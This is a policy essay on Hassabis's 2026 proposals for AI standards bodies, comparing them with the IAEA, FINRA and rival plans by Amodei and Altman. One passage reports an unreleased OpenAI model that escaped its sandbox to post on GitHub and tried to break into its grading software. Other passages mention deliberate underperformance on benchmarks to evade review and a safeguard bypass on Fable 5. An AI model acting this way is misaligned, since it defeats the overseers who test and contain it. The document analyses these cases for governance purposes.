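The danger of a model also depends on how people use it. Nuclear technology has the same problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But highly enriched uranium leaves traces that an inspector can collect on a cloth. A chip draws much the same current whether it is used to design a toxin or a medicine, and the probes can only distinguish training from other work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified limit might not address the danger.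 Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or that its model scored below the limit on some test, without showing that the model was safe.

The best argument for the kind of body Hassabis described is that testing models and counting chips each cover the other's worst gap. Testing gives some idea of what people could do with a model, which counting chips cannot, but counting chips can reveal models that nobody submitted for testing. An agency would therefore need both to certify models and to monitor data centres.

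The most serious difference is political. The IAEA's inspections rest on the NPT, a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and encouraged others to share it with them, and all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Hassabis didn't say in April what a country would get for joining his AI body.

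Belfield would use access to chips to persuade countries to join. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Most countries would have a strong reason to join because they can't make such chips themselves. The United States would have little incentive because its companies design the leading chips, and China's incentive would weaken as its own chips improved.

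The nuclear system has the same weakness, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). The IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities that they volunteer. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto sanctions against itself. An AI agency with the same rules could require inspections in most countries, but in the United States and China, the two that matter most, it could inspect only the facilities they volunteered.

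A treaty under which the two leading powers inspect each other would be a better model for them. START worked this way, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it while they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. An international agency could still inspect everyone else and run the tests. Baker and colleagues argue that a severe enough shock can bring rivals to cooperate fairly quickly, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. But if the treaty depends on such a shock, inspections may not begin until after the first disaster.

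The nuclear timetable is discouraging. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after it opened, and didn't get its comprehensive agreements until the 1970s or the Additional Protocol until 1997. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. Belfield accepts that his institutions might take years or decades, but he thinks governments can build them in stages. National institutes would begin by testing models and comparing methods, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance, and try out inspections of data centres. His case also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge concentrations of compute. It would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many small sites.

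Hassabis's April proposal matches the first of these stages and adds a certificate. Several governments already have institutes that can test models, so this part could begin without a treaty. There is no AI equivalent of the NPT, and no agreement that would let an international inspector into an American or Chinese data centre to count the chips.

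## The July 2026 plan for a US-led Standards Body

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis published a plan for the United States to set up a body that would test frontier models before release. The leading labs would probably pay most of the cost, and other countries might adopt the body's standards later. The plan does not require a treaty or put inspectors in data centres. Hassabis had promoted the idea in private for months. By the time he published it, the US government had forced two of the world's strongest models offline without an established procedure for doing so.

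### The freeze on Anthropic's models

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models early. PBS reported that he had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The signed order gives the government access up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Companies can decline to take part. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models, according to a clause quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*.

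Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, had gone on general release that week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

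A report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the controls, according to a later Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). Anthropic thought the alarm was misplaced. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. Washington lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually and released Mythos 5 to American organisations.

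Fable 5 had already been through much of what Hassabis was about to propose. In the weeks before its launch, the American government, the British government's AI institute, several private groups and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. A weakness reported after this testing led to the freeze, and nobody had agreed in advance how serious a weakness must be before the government withdraws a model. Anthropic said that if a narrow flaw were enough, frontier labs could release almost nothing. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

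OpenAI responded to the treatment of Anthropic's models by first launching its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had vetted. It released the model to the public the week before Hassabis's essay, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis told Axios that the treatment of Anthropic's models had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

### Private briefings and the G7 lunch

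The freeze can't have prompted the plan, because Hassabis had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. But the freeze probably made people more receptive to it. Hassabis told Axios that the signals from the administration were "very positive" and that the other lab leaders agreed at a high level.

On June 17, AI executives joined Trump and other leaders for a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the lunch to call for a US-led coalition that would shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The story relies on two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international testing forum. Canada responded favourably, but nobody made a binding commitment.

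The proposal for American leadership came at an awkward time, because the United States had just cut off all foreigners' access to the two models. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, took the episode as a reason to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said it showed how vulnerable other countries are if they lose access to advanced models. A government that shares this worry might still welcome American safety tests, but it would be less keen on an American body with a say over which models reach the market.

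### What the essay proposes

Hassabis describes the Standards Body in about a page of a longer essay on AGI. Most clauses of the plan are short, and several leave the hardest choice undecided.

Hassabis says the body would be a "public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation" under federal oversight, much like FINRA, but he doesn't choose between the two forms or name the agency that would oversee it. A partnership might only run tests for companies that ask, whereas a self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its industry and punishes members who break them.

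Independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board, though the essay doesn't specify how many. In the Axios interview, Hassabis described a majority-independent board, with winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) alongside members from industry and government. He expects industry to provide most of the funding and thinks the total must be enough to hire world-class researchers and buy compute for large-scale testing.

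For tests that bear on national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests AI models, but it had apparently lost influence in disputes within the administration, and its director resigned in July after about three months in the job (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

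A model would be "Frontier-class" if it met thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated, and its maker would be a Frontier Lab. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, secure their networks, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Models below the thresholds, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, while a compute threshold can only suggest it. But someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether a model needs testing. If the developer runs them, a model that deliberately scores badly could escape review.

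Regularly updating the Frontier-class threshold has the same drawback as raising a compute threshold over time. An open model that acquires a dangerous skill six months after the best closed model may no longer count as Frontier-class, so nobody would have to test it. The body could avoid this by also keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous skills, but Hassabis doesn't mention this option.

At first, labs would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment, since Hassabis's wording would let a lab share its model only a week before release. The 30-day limit matches the one in Trump's June order and is shorter than some people in the industry had expected the government to want, according to PBS.

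The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. They could check AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. The body would also promote good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable by people.

The standards body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and retire those that had become too easy. The labs would help write the tests at first. This is practical because they employ many of the people who know how, but it also means they would have seen the tests. The body would therefore later develop held-out tests, which developers could not train their models to pass. If it sent these questions to a model on a lab's computers, the lab could record them, so the body would have to run the model on its own machines or keep writing new questions.

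Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", passing it could quickly become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this and doesn't say who would decide when the tests met that standard. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to the mandatory stage. His request is reasonable, because without a roadmap the labs that helped write the tests could keep delaying that stage by saying the tests weren't ready.

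The rules could apply to every Frontier-class model, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. If the danger were serious enough, the body could tighten the system, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is the most ambitious idea in the essay, but it takes up only part of one sentence, with no details on what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

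Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. The essay does not include this timetable.

### FINRA's powers and where they come from

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses the people who work for them, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. It gets its money from members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

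FINRA's power comes from Congress. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties, which range from fines to suspension and expulsion. An expelled firm usually has to leave the securities business.

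An AI body could copy FINRA's organisation fairly easily, but not its legal powers:

| | FINRA | Standards Body at first | What the mandatory stage would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law makes brokers join | Labs take part if they want to | A law that makes passing the tests a condition of deployment |
| Oversight | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | A federal agency that Hassabis doesn't name | A law giving an agency that role for AI |
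| Money | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Payments from a handful of labs | Power to collect fees |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Bad publicity | Power to keep a model off the market, and preferably some milder penalties |

Congress has let federal agencies other than the SEC delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for the futures industry. Outside finance, a 2005 law let the federal energy regulator put a private organisation in charge of reliability standards for the power grid, with fines for companies that break them. Kahn's claim that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate in this way is therefore too strong. Congress would still have to pass a new law for AI, because none of these laws covers AI models.

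The administration could probably start the voluntary stage without Congress. It could also keep using export controls as a threat, but these are a poor substitute for the power to regulate domestic sales because they address access by foreigners. The June directive cut off Americans only because Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A lab with these controls could keep serving Americans under a similar order.

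The lack of milder penalties would also be a practical problem. A regulator that can only impose a ban will hesitate to do so over a small breach, such as an incomplete technical report, and companies will notice its reluctance.

### One model, from threshold to release

Suppose a lab finishes a model on September 1 and wants to release it on October 1. Under the two stages of the plan, things would go something like this:

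| Step | Voluntary stage | Mandatory stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets the thresholds | It counts as Frontier-class | The same |
| Submission | The lab may submit it on September 1, or a week before release, or never | The lab must submit it to deploy it in the United States |
| Testing | The body tests for cyber skills and deception, and works with a National Laboratory on biology | The same, probably with more held-out tests |
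| The model turns out to give useful help with a dangerous virus | The lab can fix it, delay it, or release it anyway | The lab has to fix it and pass |
| A user finds a way around the safeguards on October 20 | The lab works with the body on a repair | The same, unless the new law adds a power of recall |

The two stages affect a lab differently if its model gets a bad test result. If the first tests take 20 days, the repair 15 and the second tests another 20, the model is ready on October 26, almost four weeks late. Hassabis doesn't say whether the 30 days would start again after a repair. In the mandatory stage every competitor in the American market faces the same risk of delay, but in the voluntary stage a rival can release on October 1 and take the customers. That puts the lab back in the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis wants to get it out of.

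The voluntary stage would be a little stronger than that, however. After June 2026, a lab that released a model over the body's objections would have to worry about an export order. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because it hoped to avoid one. The threat works only while the labs believe that the government might act again, but it could keep a voluntary scheme going for a year or so.

The last row of the table roughly describes the Fable 5 case. Under the plan, labs would work with the body to address critical vulnerabilities found after release. The plan doesn't include an agreed scale of severity. With one, Anthropic and the government could have argued about where the Amazon researchers' method belonged on it. The Commerce Department would also keep its export powers whatever the body decided.

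### An American body or a global one

Hassabis names only FINRA as a model in the essay. He does not mention the IPCC, CERN or the IAEA, and none of them appears in Axios' account of the launch interview. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman was modeling his own plan on the IAEA, while Amodei preferred the Federal Aviation Administration as a model.

Some headlines nevertheless called the proposal global, including The Star's *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog*. Kellerman's blog post *AI* instead described it as an "entirely American" initiative by someone who had concluded that it was better to start in one country than not at all. Kellerman's description is more accurate, because an American organisation under American oversight would decide which frontier models could enter the American market. Hassabis hopes this would be a starting point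 for shared international standards, and that other countries would then reach a consensus on the worst risks and on access to the benefits. However, he suggests no forum where they might do so and doesn't offer them seats on the board.

### Labs that pay for their own examiner

FINRA is not an entirely reassuring precedent. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect, and Kahn reports other complaints. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that handle securities cases and so may have an interest in finding bad brokers, thought at least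 13 deserved the label.

An AI body could depend more on each member than FINRA does, because it would have so few. FINRA has 3,000 member firms and would lose little if one stopped paying. If one of five labs withdrew during the voluntary stage, the Standards Body might lose a fifth of its budget, as well as its access to that lab's models.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former federal AI officials and a specialist in digital policy, compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because a lab would have only one Standards Body to go to. The rating agencies had a reason to be generous because an issuer that expected a poor rating from one could try another. But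 Hassabis also wants third-party auditors to help with the assessments, and if labs can pick their own, those auditors would have the same reason to be generous.

Hassabis's main safeguard is the majority-independent board he described to Axios. FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest of their own. The article proposes dividing the funding instead, so that only neutral funds pay for deciding what counts as safe, while industry pays for shared testing equipment. This looks like an improvement, and it should be affordable, because writing a standard costs very little compared with the compute needed to apply it.

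Some critics fear a different kind of capture, in which strict rules benefit the big labs by keeping competitors out. Axios pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get a model certified, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Exempting models below the frontier would spare most small companies, but one that built a frontier model would face the full process just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Hassabis thinks the frontier label would bring prestige, though such a company would probably prefer help paying for the tests.

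### Dangers that arise before release

A review 30 days before release works less well if a model can be dangerous before customers get it. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that had got around several guardrails during internal tests. In one case, which Kahn recounts, the model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the open internet. It had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, and one was to use GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, got out through them and posted the result. In another case it looked for a way to break into the software grading its answers to see other models' solutions.

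OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards. A Standards Body would have been involved only if OpenAI had been about to release the model. A lab might use such a system privately for months, and the risk of losing control of it could be highest during that time.

The plan partly addresses this through the good practices it would encourage, such as strong internal security, and Hassabis says the body could tighten its requirements if necessary. A simple extension would be to start the review when a lab first uses a model on its own systems. But labs train many versions they never use widely, and most labs would resist outside examination of each one. The examiners would also need far more staff. The Council on Foreign Relations piece already describes people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource, and companies increasingly employ them.

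A lab may also adjust an approved model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, so an October certificate may not be much evidence about the December version. The body would have to decide which changes count as a new release. Labs can get a modest model approved and improve it afterwards if the body counts too few changes, but they will spend most of the year waiting for approval if it counts too many.

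Earlier access would also make the body a more attractive espionage target. The same authors observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, whereas a body with unreleased models from every frontier lab would be among the most valuable targets in the world. They want it to have serious protection without becoming an offshoot of the intelligence agencies.

### Open models

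Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can repair or switch off a closed model but nobody can recall published weights. Such testing is also harder to enforce for open models. An American law could make an American company wait for its test results, but a Chinese company could still publish its model in China, and people in the United States would have copies within hours.

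A market rule would still have some effect. American cloud providers and large businesses would not want to run a model that had failed or skipped the tests, and most ordinary users reach models through these companies. The body could also download a foreign model the day it came out and test it without anyone's permission, so hospitals and software companies would at least know what to prepare for. The rule would not affect people who download the weights and run them privately, including the few who want a weapon. Given Hassabis's 18-month warning about open models, this is a large gap in his plan.

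### A slowdown and antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. If the leading labs jointly decided to delay their next models, a court might well treat the decision as such an agreement, however good their motives. Hassabis doesn't discuss this.

Stock exchanges, which are also self-regulatory organisations, have faced a similar problem. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions, normally a plain antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC authority over commissions and the SEC was actively using it.

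By that reasoning, a slowdown would be fairly safe legally if a federal agency supervised it under a law that clearly allowed it. No such law would exist in the voluntary stage. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but customers and state governments still could. The labs could probably share test results and safety methods in the meantime, since that doesn't limit what anyone sells. So a slowdown may need legislation even sooner than the plan's tests do, although Hassabis presents the slowdown as something the body could add later.

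A pause would also bind only the labs that took part. A week after the essay appeared, Kahn reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had built a model, Kimi K3, that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If American labs stopped for six months while Moonshot carried on, they could expect to fall behind.

### Why other countries would comply

American allies have reasons both to accept and to resist the plan. In Chatham House's 2026 interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI*, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby argues that Europe will have to follow the United States on regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations piece expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Both may be right, since a government can rely on a standard it resents. Kahn points out that many countries'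 drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, although they have no vote in them.

China is a harder case, and Hassabis's essay never mentions it. The plan offers Chinese developers access to American customers. That should matter to a company that sells a closed model abroad, but much less to one that gives its weights away or sells mainly at home. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI and offered Chinese AI technology and training to developing countries. A country that accepts this offer has less need for a model with an American certificate.

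Control over market access gives no leverage over a system that a government builds for its own army or intelligence services. As Kahn notes, such a model could put people everywhere at risk without being for sale in the United States. This applies to American military models as much as to Chinese ones.

China might still run similar tests, because a model that escapes its developers' control is a danger to the country that built it. China could do this without joining an American organisation, and the two governments could compare methods. But they could not easily share the held-out tests, because each would have to trust the other not to pass the questions to its own labs.

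## How companies and governments responded after July 2026

Most of Hassabis's main rivals praised his plan within a week, and the White House was soon reviewing a version of it. He had hoped to have a Standards Body before the end of the year, but there is no sign that one was operating by December 5, 2026. The Trump administration instead got six technology companies to sign a one-page voluntary accord, while legislation stalled in Congress. By then the heads of the labs were also asking for a slower pace of development, which his plan had mentioned only in passing.

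### Amodei's and Altman's plans

Hassabis's essay was one of three plans that the heads of leading labs published within about five weeks. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. His company, Anthropic, had previously supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. He thought stricter laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important dangers, but that the dangers were now clear enough to test for. His system would work like this:

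1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute.
2. A qualified third party tests it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government considers the results. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it can block the release, or reverse it if the model is already out.
4. The developer promptly reports any later safety incident in those four areas.

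The government could act only on those four grounds, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. His agency and Hassabis's Standards Body could therefore use the same testers, and the main difference would be who can stop a release and how soon.

Amodei also gives a good argument against his own plan. Anthropic found that when it gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy, which favours Hassabis's approach of trying out the tests before making them compulsory. Congress could avoid this problem by naming the four risks in the law and letting the examiners revise the tests.

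Amodei wants an international coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and adopt compatible safety rules. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all would eventually join.

Altman proposed an "IAEA for AI" in the Financial Times. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, this would be a US-led international forum that certifies countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI's 2023 proposal focused on inspecting projects and tracking compute, neither of which appears in Axios' summary of Altman's.

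Altman's forum offers countries a reason to join, unlike the IAEA-style body that Hassabis described in April. The offer would be most attractive to countries without a frontier lab. China would lose less by staying out, since Moonshot's model had almost caught up with the best American ones. American allies might also wonder whether they could rely on the offer, after the US government cut off all foreigners' access to two models in June.

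| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US government, after a third party's tests | The Standards Body, under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Who pays | His essay doesn't say | Mostly the labs | Axios doesn't say |
| When the rules bind | As soon as the law takes effect | Once the voluntary tests have proved themselves | When a country or company wants access to models and markets |
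| Which countries take part | The United States, in a coalition with other democracies | The United States, with others perhaps adopting its standards later | The United States and countries that seek certification |

Who decides matters most when a test result is ambiguous. Suppose examiners find that a model gives a novice some help with a dangerous virus, but can't tell how much. Under Amodei's plan, an official would decide, and might be under political pressure to favour or punish the company. Under Hassabis's plan, the lab would decide during the voluntary stage, and later a body with a mostly independent board would decide, though it would still rely on the labs for money. Altman's forum would presumably have to consider several governments' views, which could take longer than the labs were willing to wait.

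### Praise and criticism for Hassabis's plan

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed the plan, according to Kahn. So did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions".

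Such agreement is unusual among fierce competitors, but none of these remarks committed anyone to submit a model or pay a fee. Block and Box don't build frontier models, so the tests would cost them nothing.

The most politically useful endorsement came from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI "czar" who still advises Trump. Sacks usually opposes technology regulation and anything resembling a licence, but he saw merit in Hassabis's proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. This suggests that Hassabis had judged the administration well, and that Sacks's support depended on the body's distance from the government, which was the feature safety advocates liked least.

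Critics mostly objected to the plan's use of self-regulation. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" and would inevitably create conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing to the AI horizon". Yoshua Bengio asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the body's standards and for a timetable for making the tests mandatory.

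Henein's objection is strongest against the voluntary stage, when a lab can ignore a bad result, and weaker against the mandatory stage if the board has an independent majority and a federal agency can overrule the board. Levy's charge is harder to assess because it concerns motives. Google would probably benefit from predictable rules, but its flagship model was already late, and another month of testing would not have helped Google catch up.

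### The calls for a slower pace

On July 28, two weeks after Hassabis's essay, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nobody yet has such tools in a form that the United States and China would both trust. The letter also dealt with AI systems that do research inside the labs, whereas Hassabis's tests would start only shortly before a release.

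Amodei went further on the weekend of September 12 with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised its three steps:

- Companies should let outside evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry should govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety, while keeping its export controls.

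Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' December story *AI leaders beg*. In January Hassabis had said he would probably support a pause if the other big companies were willing. Amodei was asking for less than a pause, but several of his rivals were now saying publicly that they would rather go slower. If they meant it, the American labs mainly lack assurance that the others would slow down too.

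David Sacks answered that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down, Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he put the responsibility for safety on developers and said of the warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic."

He is right that any lab can slow down alone, and a lab head who asks for regulation while racing ahead invites the question of why he doesn't slow down. But a lab that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so they need at least legal protection from Washington.

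Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, and thought the existing situation was likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same objection applies to Hassabis's plan, under which the labs would fund the standards body and help write its first tests. This is a reason to put someone outside the industry in charge of the pace of development, but it doesn't justify keeping the present pace.

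### What happened in Washington

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a similar body. According to Kahn's account of the story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was considering it. Hassabis had left open who would oversee the body he proposed, but under this proposal the SEC would do so. The SEC already supervises a self-regulatory organisation, FINRA, but it would have needed to learn about AI models almost from scratch.

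The administration does not seem to have adopted the proposal. After the July resignation, the director of the Commerce Department's standards institute temporarily led the department's existing testing centre. The administration had already replaced its original choice to lead the centre, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A Standards Body that excluded people on the same grounds would have trouble finding qualified staff, since many of the people who can test frontier models have worked at a frontier lab.

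Neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act after Amodei's September call either, according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, talked about a "partnership" with the companies. In the Senate, members of both parties on the Commerce Committee were negotiating over a bill. The lab leaders agreed on principles but not on a bill. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

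On September 29, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are asked to use outside evaluators and to give their boards an independent oversight role. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

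Like Hassabis's plan, the accord includes outside evaluation, but these reports mention no common examiner, shared set of tests or deadline for submitting models. If each company picks its own evaluators, customers will struggle to compare the results. A company can also drop the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, much as Google dropped its promises to DeepMind.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The strongest reason to want an independent examiner is that internal controls are of little use if executives can overrule them.

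The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Sacks was more positive, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Amodei's November outline

On November 30, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, "speed limits", and a power to pace the frontier. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model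 to help build the next one.

A 60-day wait would allow at most six successive models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four, even if training took no time. That would do little to slow a lab that makes one or two big advances a year, but it could stop a runaway process in which each model produced the next within days. In ordinary times, the evaluators inside the labs would matter more, because they could see a dangerous model months before anyone proposed to release it.

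Amodei again rejected a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he still believes companies can build it safely.

Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He had made the same charge in August, when Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI's risks to get the government to adopt rules that suit it. The charge is plausible for the rules on audits and risk assessments, which favour companies that already have large safety and legal teams. But it would be odd for a leading company to request a speed limit out of self-interest, because the limit would restrain whichever lab had the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up.

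*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Congress may become more receptive in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill, though the White House might not welcome one. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

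They may also want a different kind of bill. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* that voters' main worry was whether AI would "devastate my economic future or my kids' economic future". A party that campaigned on jobs might put taxes or income support ahead of a testing body.

As of early December, the administration's June order on early access and the September accord were the nearest American equivalents to the Standards Body, and both were voluntary. Anthropic had started working with evaluators inside the company, but this was its own arrangement and did not apply to other labs.

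### China, the EU and the UK

China was promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In a speech in Shanghai a few days after Hassabis's essay, Xi Jinping supported that effort and argued against letting one country dominate AI. China seems to have made no formal public response to the Standards Body, but it has little reason to join an American organisation while recruiting members for its own.

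The US and Chinese governments made some progress in September, when Xi visited the United States. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But in early October Trump dismissed the idea of working with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could be valuable if an AI system escaped its developers and began attacking computers in both countries, but it would help only after something had gone wrong and would not commit either side to test a model or slow down.

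The EU and the British government also seem not to have responded formally. Hassabis had briefed European officials before he published, so they had time to form a view. The Council on Foreign Relations piece predicted that Brussels and London would be reluctant, and recommended reserving seats for allied governments from the beginning. Reserved seats would give allies a reason to defend the body's decisions at home, but Hassabis didn't offer them, and the reports of Bessent's version don't mention them.

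### Hassabis after August

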